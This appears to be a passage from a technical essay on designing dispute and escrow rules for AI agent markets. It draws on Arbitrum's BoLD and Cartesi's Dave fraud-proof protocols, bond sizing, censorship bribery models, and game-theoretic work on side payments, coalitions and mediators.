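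Under their assumptions, an auction that earns the seller as much as possible can have only two of three properties: bidders submit one sealed bid each, honest bidding is always best for them, and the auction is credible, meaning the auctioneer has no reason to cheat. If the winner of a sealed auction pays its own bid, honest bidding is not always best. An auction with rising prices gives up single sealed bids, but it keeps the auctioneer honest because a fake bid may drive away the real bidder. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) shows that if the seller has private information, for example about its own costs, no sealed auction that maximises its profit is credible.

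The same test applies to the mediator described earlier, whose rule is to let two strong agents fight half the time. A custodian that earns more from long disputes could let them fight every time, and neither agent would see anything the rules don't allow. Only someone with records of many disputes could notice that the rate was 100 per cent instead of 50.

*Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (Lovén, Gujar and colleagues, 2026) extends Akbarpour and Li's result to markets where AI agents buy computing services. One of its remedies is for the operator to publish all messages, or to publish sealed versions first and open them later, so everyone can check the result. This also requires a list of genuine participants, because an operator could otherwise invent a bidder whose messages look valid.

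Their other remedy is to separate the operator from the revenue, because the guarantee fails if the operator has any ownership stake. In the cases they computed, though, the gains from cheating were modest. The operator gained at most about 0.02 per cent of the market's expected value by manipulating prices, and 0.9 to 2.2 per cent by inventing bids.

Publishing every message would ruin confidential mediation. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) describes how an operator can commit to secret rules in a way that lets the players detect any departure from them. An escrow platform could more simply let an auditor open a random sample of sealed cases after they end. The platform could make bribery harder by drawing the auditor by lot only after the cases end.

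An honest operator can still receive false information. Lovén and colleagues find that a supplier that gets a share of the payments for its service can profit by understating how much it can supply, and neither of their two remedies prevents this. A carrier that earns a commission on completed sales has a similar reason to report a delivery that never happened, so the custodian should pay it a separate fee for the delivery record, the same whether or not the goods arrived.

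## How do blockchain dispute protocols limit delay by coordinated attackers?

Some blockchain systems already handle disputes where the attackers may want only delay and one actor may control every hostile account. Their designers have had to work out how long a group of false claimants can keep a dispute open and what it costs them. An escrow custodian would need to know the same things.

### How a rollup settles a disagreement

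Ethereum is a public blockchain on which thousands of computers repeat every transaction, which makes cheating hard but is slow and expensive. A rollup runs transactions on its own computers and reports only the results to Ethereum. An optimistic rollup treats each report as correct unless somebody challenges it in time, usually within about a week. On Arbitrum One, one of the largest, a participant called a validator posts a report about once an hour. A user who wants to move money back to Ethereum must wait until the report covering the withdrawal is final.

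Ethereum stores the list of transactions but doesn't run them, so it can't tell whether a claim about the result is correct. Anyone else can check by running them, because the starting balances and the rules fully determine the result. An attacker whose false claim was accepted could withdraw other people's money. Even an attacker who loses can do damage, because an open dispute can hold up every pending withdrawal. *Dave* (Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira, 2024) mentions extortion and attacks by a rival protocol on a rollup's reputation as possible motives. The rival would be an outside beneficiary, like the competitor in the escrow example.

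Ethereum can settle these disputes with little computation because the two sides first use bisection to narrow down what they disagree about. Suppose Daria claims to know the result of a computation with 1,024 steps, and Charlie says she is wrong. Daria has to state the result after step 512. If Charlie disagrees with that too, their disagreement starts in the first half; otherwise, it starts in the second. They repeat this with the disputed half, and after ten rounds a single step is left. Ethereum checks that step to determine who is right. Doubling the number of steps adds only one round, so a billion steps take about 30 rounds.

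### One clock for the whole dispute

A losing side can stop replying, so disputes need a time limit. But an honest side may also miss a deadline because an attacker has blocked its replies. Rollup designers usually assume that an attacker could keep someone's transactions off Ethereum for up to a week before the community stepped in. If each of 30 replies had its own one-week deadline, a dispute could last 30 weeks.

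Dispute protocols usually limit delay with a chess clock. Each side gets one allowance of time for the whole dispute, and its clock runs only while it is due to move. *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) sets this allowance, called the challenge period, at the longest plausible blockage plus the few hours needed to make the moves. If both sides stall, a match can last at most two challenge periods, or about two weeks. *A Secure Sequencer and Data Availability Committee for Rollups (Extended Version)* (2025) describes two weeks per game as the general consensus among Ethereum researchers and rollup projects.

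A custodian could apply the same rule to A and B by giving each side a total time allowance, such as two days, for all its messages. A side that stalls could then add only two days to the dispute, whereas a limit of one day per message would let it add 40 days over 40 messages.

Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ* describes how separate delays can add up for chains that settle their disputes on another rollup instead of on Ethereum. If the program that orders transactions on that rollup goes offline, each move in a challenge may have to wait 24 hours, so a challenge with 50 moves could take 50 days. Arbitrum's software now limits this with a shared allowance for unexpected delays. Once the allowance runs out, the wait for each later move becomes much shorter.

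### One challenger at a time, or all at once

A chess clock limits the length of one match, but an attacker can open many accounts. The dispute system that Arbitrum introduced in 2020 let each account play only one match at a time. Alvarez and colleagues describe how an attacker with ten accounts could exploit this rule. One account posts a false claim. The other nine back the correct claim, challenge the first account and then lose on purpose, as slowly as possible. If the attacker can also control the order of transactions, no honest party can play until those matches end. With N accounts, the delay is roughly 2N challenge periods, so ten accounts could cause about 20 weeks of delay for the price of ten deposits. Arbitrum therefore let only known parties on a list take part.

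Playing all the matches at once avoids the queue but multiplies the work. In the old system, honest parties couldn't rely on each other, because someone who backed the correct claim might be planning to lose on purpose. Each honest party had to post its own deposit and fight every false claim. Five honest parties facing 1,000 false claims would have to play 5,000 matches. An attacker could win just by making them run out of money.

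### BoLD: defending a claim instead of a player

BoLD (Bounded Liquidity Delay), developed by researchers at Offchain Labs, the company behind Arbitrum, replaced the old system on Arbitrum One on 12 February 2025. Unlike in the old system, a claim in BoLD commits its author to the entire history of the computation as well as the final result, an approach Nehab and Teixeira introduced in 2022. The claim contains a short cryptographic fingerprint of all the intermediate results, and each later move must include proof that it matches the fingerprint.

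An attacker that backs the correct claim can no longer lose on purpose by giving a wrong midpoint, because the system would reject it. If the attacker stops making moves, any honest party can take over. Honest parties need only one copy of the correct claim, and they can defend it together without knowing or trusting each other.

Each claim also has its own clock, which runs while nobody contradicts the claim. The claim wins when its clock has run for a full challenge period. An attacker can stop the clock by posting a conflicting claim. The honest side then splits its claim in two, and the clock runs again until the attacker contradicts one of the halves. Each exchange halves the disagreement, so the attacker eventually runs out of moves. A thousand false claims can be disputed at the same time, so they take no longer than one, as long as the honest side can afford to answer them all.

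According to Arbitrum's page on the economics of disputes, a claim becomes final within 14 days: seven days in which anyone can challenge it, and up to seven more to resolve a last-second challenge. But a false claim alone doesn't seem enough to cause the second week of delay. Shoup, one of BoLD's designers, says in the comparison *Fraud Proof Protocols* that an attacker who can't block honest transactions adds only a few hours. This fits how the clock works, because a claim that has stood unchallenged for almost seven days keeps credit for that time when a dispute begins.

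### Setting the bond by the harm from delay

To post a claim on Arbitrum One, a validator must deposit a bond, which it loses if the claim is false. Arbitrum bases the size of the bond on what a delay could cost users. In October 2024 the rollup held about $3.4 billion in assets from Ethereum. If everybody wanted to withdraw at once and could have earned 5 per cent a year elsewhere, one extra week would cost them

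$3.4 billion × 0.05 × 1/52 = $3.27 million.

The bond is 3,600 ETH, Ethereum's currency. At the same page's price of about $2,560 per ETH, that is $9.2 million, nearly three times the estimated harm.

But the margin between the bond and the cost of delay depends on how much money is at risk. Arbitrum's FAQ puts the total value on Arbitrum One at about $17 billion. Delaying all of it for a week would cost $16 million, more than the bond. *AIP BOLD Security Analysis*, a pre-launch review of BoLD by red-swan and michael-oz of the security firm OpenZeppelin, recommended that Arbitrum track the price of ETH, interest rates and the amount of money held.

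A bond based on the harm to users also may not exceed an attacker's gain. If a rival rollup expected to earn $20 million from customers leaving Arbitrum, it would still profit after losing the $9.2 million bond.

BoLD requires smaller bonds as a dispute narrows. The full computation is too long to compare at once, so the protocol narrows the disagreement to one block of transactions, then to a group of steps, and then to a single step. Each party that opens one of the two later stages must post another bond, 555 ETH for the first and 79 ETH for the second. The bonds shrink because an attacker that posts ten false claims at one level can force the defence to post ten bonds at the next. Ten false claims cost the attacker 36,000 ETH in bonds, and the ten replies cost the defence 5,550 ETH. Including transaction fees, Arbitrum calculates that attackers must spend $6.46 for every $1 the defence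 spends, even when fees are very high.

Arbitrum's pages don't all give the same figures:

| | Main figure | Also given |
|---|---|---|
| Bond for posting a claim | 3,600 ETH | 200 ETH, as an example |
| Bonds inside a dispute | 555 and 79 ETH | 1,110 ETH in total |
| Attacker's cost for each 1 spent on defence | 6.46 | 10 |
| Challenge period | 7 days | 6.4 days |
| Longest wait | 14 days | 12.8 days |

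The bonds of 3,600, 555 and 79 ETH are probably current, because they appear on all three main pages. The ratio of 10 and the total of 1,110 seem to come from an earlier proposal. Arbitrum's *BoLD*, a technical guide, gives 6.4 days as the current setting, which Arbitrum's members can change, so seven days may be a rounded figure.

When the defence wins, it gets its bonds back and the attacker loses everything it staked. But the defence might not raise enough money in time. Against an attacker with $1 billion, it would need about $155 million. Nehab and colleagues point out that an attacker who outspends the honest side by more than 6.5 to 1 could win and take everything the rollup holds. To reduce this risk, Arbitrum lets anyone contribute to a shared pool that posts the bond for a correct claim. People with billions of dollars at stake have a strong reason to contribute, but they would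 have only days to do it.

### Why the winner shouldn't collect the loser's bond

If a liar's bond goes to whoever exposes the lie, the liar can report itself through a second account, like the seller in the delivery example. *Hollow Victory* (Lee, 2025) shows that this works even after an honest validator has challenged the claim. The attacker quickly challenges the claim from its second account and lets that account win first. If the first successful challenger receives 95 per cent of a bond of 100, the attacker loses only 5, so it could repeat the attack 20 times for the price of one full bond.

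An attacker without a second account in place could auction the right to win. In Lee's model, n validators bid, the highest bidder wins, and it pays the attacker the second-highest bid. The reward is worth nearly the same to all of them, with small differences spread over a range μ. If D is the deposit and α the share that goes to the winner, the attacker expects to lose

(1 − α)D + 2μ/(n + 1).

With D = 100, α = 0.95, μ = 3 and five bidders, the loss is 6. The winning validator gains only 0.5 on average, before the cost of taking part. More competition or a larger reward for challengers makes the attack even cheaper.

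Lee probably overestimates how many validators would bid. The paper compares the cost of taking part with the winner's gain of 0.5, but a validator doesn't know whether it will win. With a one-in-five chance of winning, it can expect to gain only 0.1. But even if just two validators bid, the attacker loses only 7.

Arbitrum avoids most of this problem by paying defenders only 1 per cent of the forfeited bonds and sending the rest to a treasury that its members control. An attacker that defends against itself therefore loses at least 99 per cent of the bonds it forfeits. This fits the earlier conclusion that delay charges should go to someone with no influence over how long the dispute lasts. But it also gives strangers little to gain from defending the rollup, which adds to the verifier's dilemma. Arbitrum plans to refund defenders' transaction fees and to pay the validator that posts claims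 3 to 4 per cent annual interest on its bond.

Other rules could allow larger rewards. Lee suggests holding the reward until every challenge to a claim has finished, so that the attacker gains nothing by winning first. Alternatively, Lee suggests having validators submit sealed challenges and open them together. The OpenZeppelin reviewers suggest paying defenders more when the dispute causes less delay, or waiting six months before paying them. The wait would tie up the money of an attacker disputing with itself, and Arbitrum's members could cancel the payment if they noticed the attack.

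### Dave: a cheaper defence and a longer wait

Nehab and colleagues, who work on a competing system called Cartesi, designed Dave so that one person with little money could defeat a very rich attacker. Like BoLD, it ties each claim to a full history. It runs a tournament so that the defence doesn't have to answer every false claim at once.

With its recommended settings, Dave puts the surviving claims into groups of four at the start of each round. Each claim plays the other three in its group at the same time, and a round lasts 18 hours. A claim that fails to win its group gets a mark, and 21 marks eliminate it. Dave doesn't eliminate a claim after one loss, because there is no way to tell whether the claim's supporters refused to move or an attacker blocked them. But blocking the honest side for a round uses up at least eight hours of the attacker's one week of blocking, so blocking can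 cause at most 21 losses.

Dave also groups claims that have similar numbers of marks. Otherwise an attacker could keep matching its fresh claims against ones that were nearly eliminated, and let the fresh ones win. Nehab and colleagues estimate that, without the grouping, a well-funded attacker could delay the result for several months.

Each round pushes most of the false claims closer to elimination, so the delay grows only logarithmically with the number of false claims. The delays below come from the paper's calculations, and the cost assumes a bond of 3 ETH per claim.

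| False claims | Attacker's lost bonds | Longest dispute | If the attacker also blocks transactions for a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 48 ETH | 22 days | 37 days |
| 256 | 768 ETH | 27 days | 42 days |
| 4,096 | 12,288 ETH | 30 days | 45 days |
| About 1 million | 3.1 million ETH | 35 days | 50 days |

Nehab and colleagues say that disputes finish within two to five challenge periods, but the table supports this only if the attacker doesn't block transactions. If the attacker does, resolving a dispute with a million false claims could take seven weeks. They also propose a version with ten-hour rounds that would take four weeks in the same situation, but they haven't proved that it can't have a worse outcome.

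They compare the cost of defending against an attacker that spends 3 million ETH:

| | Bond | Other expenses | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoLD as used on Arbitrum | 3,600 ETH | 461,539 ETH | 1 week |
| BoLD with a single stage | 1,000 ETH | 3,000 ETH | 1 week |
| Dave | 3 ETH | 7 ETH | 5 weeks |

Shoup argues that the single-stage version is the fair comparison, since both it and Dave use a cryptographic proof to settle the last disputed block. Suppose the attacker has a budget T, each claim needs a bond B, and answering one false claim costs P in fees. The attacker can post T/B false claims, so the defence needs at most

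C = (T/B) × P + B.

The cost of defence, C, is lowest when B = √(TP), which gives C = 2√(TP). With T = 3 million ETH and P = 1.3 ETH, the defence needs about 4,000 ETH. If the attacker's budget quadruples, the cost of defence doubles in single-stage BoLD, quadruples in the version on Arbitrum, and hardly changes in Dave.

Shoup's main objection to Dave is that its bond is too small for the delay an attacker can cause. In the version with shorter rounds, one false claim adds 1.75 days without any blocking, and eight add five days. Shoup estimates that a 1.75-day delay does about 200 ETH of harm if everybody on Arbitrum One is trying to leave, 24 ETH if an attacker targets one very large withdrawal, and 1.4 ETH in an ordinary week. Dave's bond of 3 ETH covers the harm only in an ordinary week.

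The same method makes BoLD's bond look very high in ordinary times. At the usual rate of withdrawals, a full week of delay would cost users about 22 ETH in lost interest, compared with a bond of 3,600 ETH. Lost interest leaves out the harm to users who urgently need their money, but the gap is large. Choosing between the two designs therefore partly means choosing whether to protect users who need their money during a panic or honest validators who don't have 3,600 ETH.

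Requiring a larger bond for each new claim could reduce that conflict. Shoup describes a rule from the BoLD paper under which the first claim in a dispute requires a bond of P, the second 2P, the third 3P and so on. An attacker that posts 100 false claims pays about 5,000P, while the honest side needs about 200P, even if it posts its claim last. Opening more accounts doesn't help the attacker, because the bond depends only on the number of claims. An escrow custodian could price motions or appeals in the same way.

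Cheaper checking may eventually matter more than either design. Shoup estimates that after about ten false claims, the defence could prove an hour's worth of transactions correct in one go, so it would need no more than 1.8 ETH in total, however many false claims there were. Routinely proving every hour's transactions could cost about $14 million a year, so it makes sense to do it only when somebody starts a dispute.

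### Paying to block the other side's moves

All these designs allow about a week in case an attacker blocks honest transactions. Berger, Felten and colleagues (2025) ask in *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* whether a week is enough against an attacker who pays bribes. Every 12 seconds, one computer on Ethereum chooses which transactions to include in the next block. The defence offers that computer a fee to include a move, and the attacker can offer more to leave it out.

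A week contains T = 50,000 blocks, and the defence needs to get about N = 60 moves through. To win, the attacker has to block all but 59 of the 50,000 attempts. If the defence has a budget D and offers D/N each time, the attacker therefore needs a budget A of at least

A = D × (T − N + 1)/N, or about 832 times D.

If the attacker is willing to spend $10 billion, roughly what it could steal from Arbitrum, the defence needs $12 million, enough to offer $200,000 per move. The defence pays only when a move gets through, while the attacker pays for nearly every block.

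The estimate falls to $5.6 million if about 2 per cent of the computers ignore bribes and follow Ethereum's standard rules, which Berger and colleagues consider realistic. To keep a move out of a block built by one of these computers, the attacker has to fill the whole block with its own transactions. If each member of a committee of 20 could insist on including a move, the defence would need less than $1 million.

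Shortening the challenge period from a week to one day would raise the budget that the defence needs from $12 million to about $85 million, by the same formula. Honest users have to wait longer with a week-long period, but it also protects them because the attacker has to keep paying.

The model leaves out Ethereum's base fee, which rises quickly when blocks stay full. This makes it expensive to keep filling them, though an attacker might also find a way to exploit the rise. The model also leaves out the possibility that an attacker could open several disputes at once, in which case the defence would need more moves.

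### What the guarantee depends on

BoLD and Dave can guarantee that the correct claim wins because anyone can calculate the correct answer. Calculation can't settle whether goods arrived, so in a dispute like that it can't expose a group of colluding agents. A purchasing platform could still use bisection for narrower questions, such as whether an invoice follows from an agreed price list or whether software passes an agreed test. Bisection would be harder to use for a language model's output, because both sides would have to get exactly the same result from the same input.

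The referee also has to be neutral. Both designs assume that Ethereum eventually processes every valid move correctly. An escrow custodian that loses one side's messages, or lets the other side's in first, can decide who runs out of time. It could reduce that risk by having an outside service record when each message arrives. Even an honest referee can make mistakes if its program has a bug, and Arbitrum's technical guide acknowledges such bugs as an exception to its guarantee.

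Finally, somebody honest must be watching and have enough money to respond, which Lee notes that all fast dispute protocols assume. The OpenZeppelin reviewers add that the last honest validator would have a reason to cheat, because nobody would be left to challenge it. They therefore recommend that Arbitrum monitor the number of active validators.

This protection may be too expensive for a small system. Arbitrum Nova, a sister chain with about $46 million, also runs BoLD, but Arbitrum recommended that only approved validators post claims there. A bond of 3,600 ETH would equal a fifth of the money on the chain. A week's delay would cost Nova's users only about $44,000, or 17 ETH, but the fees for fighting a dispute on Ethereum don't shrink with the size of the chain. At Shoup's prices, answering one false claim costs about $2,600, so a $100 escrow would need a much cheaper referee.

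## Which rules survive side payments and coalitions?

The designer of a rollup can largely ignore side payments, because anyone can calculate the right result. An escrow custodian can't check the outcome this way, so it has to consider what happens if somebody pays A or B to stay in the dispute. The competitor that earns g = 3 per hour from the deadlock has an obvious reason to do so.

### Paying the disputants to stay

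Suppose the competitor publicly commits to pay each disputant s per hour for as long as both stay in. The custodian charges each of them f per hour and sends the money to an outside fund. As before, A and B are alike and neither expects the other to quit at once. Waiting now costs each of them c + f − s per hour, so the dispute lasts V/(2(c + f − s)) hours on average. The competitor keeps g − 2s per hour, and its expected profit is

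(g − 2s)V/(2(c + f − s)).

The competitor's expected profit rises with s exactly when g > 2(c + f), that is, when an hour of deadlock earns the competitor more than it costs A and B together. With g = 3 and c = 1, a charge f above 0.5 per hour on each side makes the subsidy unprofitable. The table gives the expected profit.

| Charge on each side | No subsidy | Subsidy of 0.5 each | Subsidy of 0.9 each |
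|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 200 | 600 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 50 | 40 | 29 |

Without a charge, a subsidy of 0.9 lengthens the average dispute from 50 hours to 500. A charge of 2 removes the reason to pay A and B, but the competitor still makes 50 from a dispute it does nothing to prolong, so it might pay somebody to start one. An agent in this contest expects to break even, so a small payment could persuade an agent with no real claim to file one, unless the custodian accepts claims only from the parties named in the order. The charge needed to remove the reason for a subsidy also depends on how much outsiders earn in total. If two competitors each earn 3 per hour and share the cost of the subsidy, the charge has to exceed 2.

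A secret payment to one side is much harder to stop. In this equilibrium A breaks even on average however long it is willing to stay, so a small payment is enough to persuade it never to quit. If B suspects nothing, the dispute ends only when B gives up, which takes twice as long on average. With a charge of 2, the competitor pays perhaps 1 and its income rises from 50 to 100, while B loses 100 on average instead of breaking even. A higher charge shortens all these disputes, but the secret payment still doubles their length.

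If B finds out about the subsidy, it has no reason to wait for a rival that won't quit, so it concedes at once. A then takes the escrow, and the competitor never has to pay. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, use the same effect for a good purpose. In their example, two firms want their negotiating agents to share a message format but disagree about which one. An outside party promises a bonus of 8 to a firm that chooses free-form language when the other doesn't. Both firms then choose free-form language, and nobody collects the bonus. Forcing agents to disclose side payments would keep B from waiting in vain, but it would also let the competitor intimidate B with a promise that costs nothing.

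### Four standards of stability

With a charge of 2, the outcome in the escrow example is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by changing its own plan while the others keep to theirs. A strong equilibrium also requires that no group can change its plans in a way that benefits every member. The outcome doesn't meet this requirement, because A and the competitor both gain from the secret payment.

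Very few outcomes pass that test. *Coalitions and Mediators in Multiagent Games*, a student survey, gives an example in which three players get 1 each. Two of them could switch strategies together and get 2 each, leaving the third with nothing, but each could then get 3 by betraying its partner. A coalition-proof equilibrium only has to withstand joint deviations that no member or smaller group within the coalition would then want to abandon, so this plan doesn't rule one out.

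Coalition-proof outcomes can be worse for everyone than another possible outcome. In another of the survey's examples, three players could get 0, 0 and 10, but the first two would then switch strategies together, getting 1 each and leaving the third with −5. The only coalition-proof outcome gives them −1, −1 and 5. All three would prefer the first outcome but can't reach it, because the first two can't be trusted not to switch.

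The coalition-proof test seems too lenient for AI agents because it assumes that partners can't bind each other, whereas two agents can put their deal into a contract that pays out automatically. In the survey's first example, such a contract would secure 2 for each agent. Moreno and Wooders (1996) also point out that the original definition doesn't let players correlate their moves. Two programs can do this easily by sharing a random number.

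Even strong equilibrium is too weak a standard if one owner runs several accounts, because the owner doesn't need every account to gain. One account can lose 30 so that another makes 50. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007) uses a stricter condition, strong resilience, for cases where one player controls the coalition. It requires that no group up to a given size can make any of its members better off, even if other members lose.

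Under a standard that the economists Laffont and Martimort developed in the late 1990s, a mechanism is collusion-proof if agents can't gain by signing a side contract about what to report and whom to pay. In their model, colluders have private information, so they must first get each other to tell the truth. A and the competitor might fail to agree on a price if the competitor hides how much it earns from the deadlock. Sybil identities, which are accounts with the same owner, are the hardest coalition to break up because they have no reason to hide information from each other.

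### Side payments between the disputants

Payments between A and B can settle a dispute, so a custodian wouldn't want to ban them all. But Jackson and Wilkie showed that binding promises of payment can make matters worse. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) illustrates this with a game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. The first driver gets 1 and the second gets 2 if only the first swerves, and they get 2 and 0 respectively if only the second does. Each loses 10 in a crash, and both get nothing if both swerve.

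The first driver now promises to pay the second 20 if the first swerves and the second doesn't. Swerving could then leave the first driver with −19, so the first does better by going straight whatever the second does. The second driver then has to swerve. The first gets 2, and the total payoff falls from 3 to 2, although the first never has to pay the 20.

Two sides can trap each other by each promising to pay the other if they concede. Suppose A and B each promise that, if they concede first, they will pay the other 200. Winning is then worth 500 more than losing, because the winner gets the escrow of 100, receives 200 and avoids paying 200. With running costs of 1 per hour, each side concedes at a rate of 1/500 per hour, and the average dispute lasts 250 hours instead of 50.

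Geffner and colleagues propose letting agents make promises only in small, public steps, and moving to the next step only if everyone agrees. For example, two players might get nothing unless they move to a new arrangement worth 10 to the first and −3 to the second. The first player promises the second player 1 in each of six rounds, which changes the new arrangement's payoffs to 4 and 3. If either player departs from the plan, the promises stop and both go back to the old arrangement. Each promise is too small to make going back irrational, so the threat to do so remains credible. The paper proves that a procedure of this kind can reach the highest total payoff in nearly all games where doing so benefits everyone.

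The proof covers only agents that deviate alone and make all their promises through the procedure. The competitor can still pay A privately to vote against the next step. Giving the competitor its own vote would be worse, because it could then end the process without paying anyone.

Whether the payer or the recipient names the price also matters. The earlier result that a rival's offer can never make peace secure applies when one side offers to pay the other to leave. Lu and colleagues find that peace can be secure if a player instead requests a payment for its own exit. The request must equal the lowest value the other side could place on the prize. If B values a delivery slot between 40 and 100, A asks for 40, and B accepts whatever its actual value is. This peace is secure only under certain conditions, one of which is that A's own possible values differ by no more than 40.

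Paying claimants to leave will attract more of them. An owner that can open ten accounts could ask for ten exit payments. A custodian might allow requests for exit payments between two named parties but not in an open contest.

### Letting a mediator make the moves

Mediators in research on coalitions make moves for the agents that authorise them, and everyone knows in advance what they will do. The survey's example is a prisoner's dilemma, which fits a dispute where each side either makes a fair offer or holds out. Each side gets 3 if both make fair offers and 1 if both hold out. If only one holds out, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by holding out whatever the other does, so both end up with 1.

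We now add a mediator that makes fair offers if both sides delegate to it and holds out for its client if only one does. A's payoff is listed first.

| | B delegates | B makes a fair offer | B holds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A delegates | 3, 3 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| A makes a fair offer | 0, 4 | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A holds out | 1, 1 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B delegates, A gets 3 by delegating, 1 by holding out and nothing by making a fair offer itself. Whatever B does, delegating is at least as good for A as either alternative. No outcome gives A and B more than 6 in total, so they can't both gain by leaving the mediator together, even if one pays the other. Both holding out is still an equilibrium, but neither side has a good reason to choose it.

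The arrangement is much weaker against a payment from outside. Suppose the competitor earns 3 if both hold out. It would have to pay more than 4 to compensate both for leaving the mediator, but it only has to bribe one. If A holds out, the mediator holds out for B to protect it from exploitation, so bribing A is enough to cause a deadlock. A loses 2 by holding out, so the competitor can pay A slightly more than 2 and keep almost 1. A fee of more than 1 for refusing to delegate would make this bribe unprofitable.

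According to Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that in symmetric games, where all players have the same options and payoffs, some mediator can always achieve the best total outcome with everyone willing to delegate. That guarantee concerns agents that deviate alone, but Monderer and Tennenholtz were mainly interested in mediators that also withstand groups that deviate together. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, in *Routing Mediators*, compared mediators that have different information and found a natural class that can achieve fair and efficient outcomes that no group wants to deviate from. Disputants with different evidence and budgets are not symmetric, so a custodian can't assume that a suitable mediator exists.

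Finding a mediator that withstands coalitions is difficult because ten agents can form 1,023 groups, and twenty can form more than a million. Ivanov and colleagues trained a mediator by trial and error alongside simple learning agents, but left coalitions to future work. When they rewarded the mediator only for raising the total payoff, some agents refused to delegate or exploited those that did. Adding constraints to protect each agent's interests corrected both problems, and the mediator could achieve more when agents had to delegate for several steps at a time.

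Punishing agents that stay out can also hurt those that delegate to the mediator. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) describes agents booking tables at restaurants with limited space. To punish one agent that books for itself, the mediator sends all its clients to the same restaurant, so many of them go hungry as well. A gentler rule is to cancel the deal when only one side delegates. Agents can vote for this rule in the simulated market in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026). With the escrow, though, the competitor might want the deal to be cancelled.

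*Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (2026) describes a related scheme in which the mediator enforces payments between agents as well as their moves. The scheme's stated guarantee again covers only agents that deviate alone.

*Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) explains that agents can simulate a trusted mediator by exchanging messages if fewer than a third of them are malicious. Beyond this limit, the simulation fails in some games. Two disputants therefore can't count on replacing the custodian this way. A platform with ten participating agents could tolerate three malicious ones, but only if it knows that the ten have different owners.

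### Disputes with many parties

Some deadlocks end as soon as any one party gives in, as when several suppliers wait for somebody else to pay for a missing delivery record. Suppose the record costs 20 and each supplier values the end of the deadlock at 60, so a supplier that pays gains 40. If each hour of delay reduces that gain by 1 per cent, a supplier loses 0.4 by waiting an hour but saves 20 if another supplier pays in that time. It will therefore wait only if there is at least a 2 per cent chance per hour that another supplier pays.

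With two suppliers, each pays at a rate of 0.02 per hour and the average wait is 25 hours. With ten, the combined rate of the other nine only has to be 0.02, so each pays at about 0.0022 per hour and the average wait is 45 hours. Adding more suppliers lengthens the average wait, but never beyond 50 hours.

Fake participants can do far more damage. If the competitor controls eight of the ten accounts and will never pay, but the two real suppliers mistake those accounts for suppliers like themselves, the average wait rises to 225 hours. The real suppliers would probably become suspicious before then.

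These suppliers are identical. In Li's model, where they can differ, at most one might pay at the very start. Some of the others may not consider paying until later, because someone else is likely enough to pay early on. When one of them starts to consider it, those already considering it become slower to pay. A custodian that sees no movement from one party shouldn't conclude that it will never pay.

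In other disputes, everyone except the winner has to quit. Bulow and Klemperer (1999), in *The Generalized War of Attrition*, found that if players competing for a single prize stop paying when they quit, all but two drop out immediately, even though each privately knows what the prize is worth to it. If quitters keep paying until the whole contest ends, the number of rivals doesn't affect how long each player stays. A custodian should therefore stop charging a claimant as soon as it withdraws, which might reduce five claimants to two at once.

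Disputes that can be settled only with everyone's consent are likely to be the slowest. Suppose ten suppliers must all sign a release that would save them 100 in total. Each knows that its signature is essential and demands 15 for it. The demands add up to 150, which is more than the release would save, so there is no deal. Five suppliers with the same demand would ask for 75 in total and could settle.

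*Veto Players and Civil War Duration* (Cunningham, 2006) found that civil wars lasted longer when they had more "veto players", parties able to keep a war going on their own. It used monthly data on the parties to civil wars that began after the Second World War. Cunningham argues that with more veto players, fewer agreements suit everyone, the parties know less about each other, and each is tempted to hold out and sign last. The finding is a correlation, and wars that are hard to end for other reasons may also produce more armed factions. But his reasons would apply equally to suppliers with a shared escrow.

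Requiring eight signatures out of ten instead of all ten would weaken the holdouts and make a deadlock harder to buy. If the settlement is worth 10 to each supplier, the competitor can block a unanimous deal by paying one of them slightly more than 10. Under the eight-signature rule, it must bribe three, which should cost about 30. The price could be much lower, though, because a supplier that expects three others to block the deal anyway loses nothing by taking a small bribe. The custodian must also stop eight suppliers from voting to take the other two's money, for example by requiring that everyone recover the same fraction of what they are owed. It should weight votes by the value of the original orders, since an owner can create extra accounts more easily than extra orders.

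### Testing the five rules

A time limit alone caps the profit from preventing a settlement between A and B, but doesn't remove it. If the custodian splits the escrow after 10 hours, waiting costs A and B 20 in total and earns the competitor 30. The competitor can still pay both to refuse an earlier settlement, but its profit is at most 10. Adding a delay charge of just over 0.5 per hour removes that profit. The two rules work well together because the charge determines whether paying for an hour of deadlock is profitable, and the limit caps how many hours the competitor can buy.

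Spending caps hold up well against outside money. If A may file a hundred motions, that limit applies no matter who pays for them. The competitor can help A only by filing under its own name, so the custodian should count supporters' submissions towards the cap of the side they support.

Pauses are easier to abuse, because the competitor can pay either side to call one. A rule that allows one free 24-hour pause per position is reasonable when there are two positions. But if ten claimants each want a different division, the rule permits 240 hours of free pauses, worth 720 to the competitor. The custodian therefore also needs to limit the total length of free pauses in one dispute.

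Arbitration is most vulnerable before it begins, because if both sides have to consent after the dispute has started, the competitor can pay one of them to refuse. A might expect 50 from an arbitrator and nothing from a war of attrition, so a bribe of just over 50 would be enough. Without a delay charge, the competitor would still profit, because it expects to make 150 from the deadlock. If both sides consent when they place the order, the competitor can't block arbitration this way. The competitor can then gain only from the hours the arbitration takes, which is a good reason to fix a date for the ruling and set a default in case a party doesn't turn up.

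A verifier can block a settlement by withholding its report. If three verifiers must all sign a delivery report, the competitor has to silence only one, but if any two signatures are enough, it has to silence two. The verifiers' deposits should cover missed reports as well as false ones, because silence can be as valuable to the competitor as a lie.

Charging every account for delay makes duplicate accounts more expensive, but an owner can use an account with no money, let the charges build up and abandon it. The custodian should therefore collect the charge in advance. It should allocate whatever it gives away, such as free pauses, votes and filing allowances, according to something that an owner can't multiply cheaply, much as BoLD can charge for false claims by their number, regardless of who posted them.

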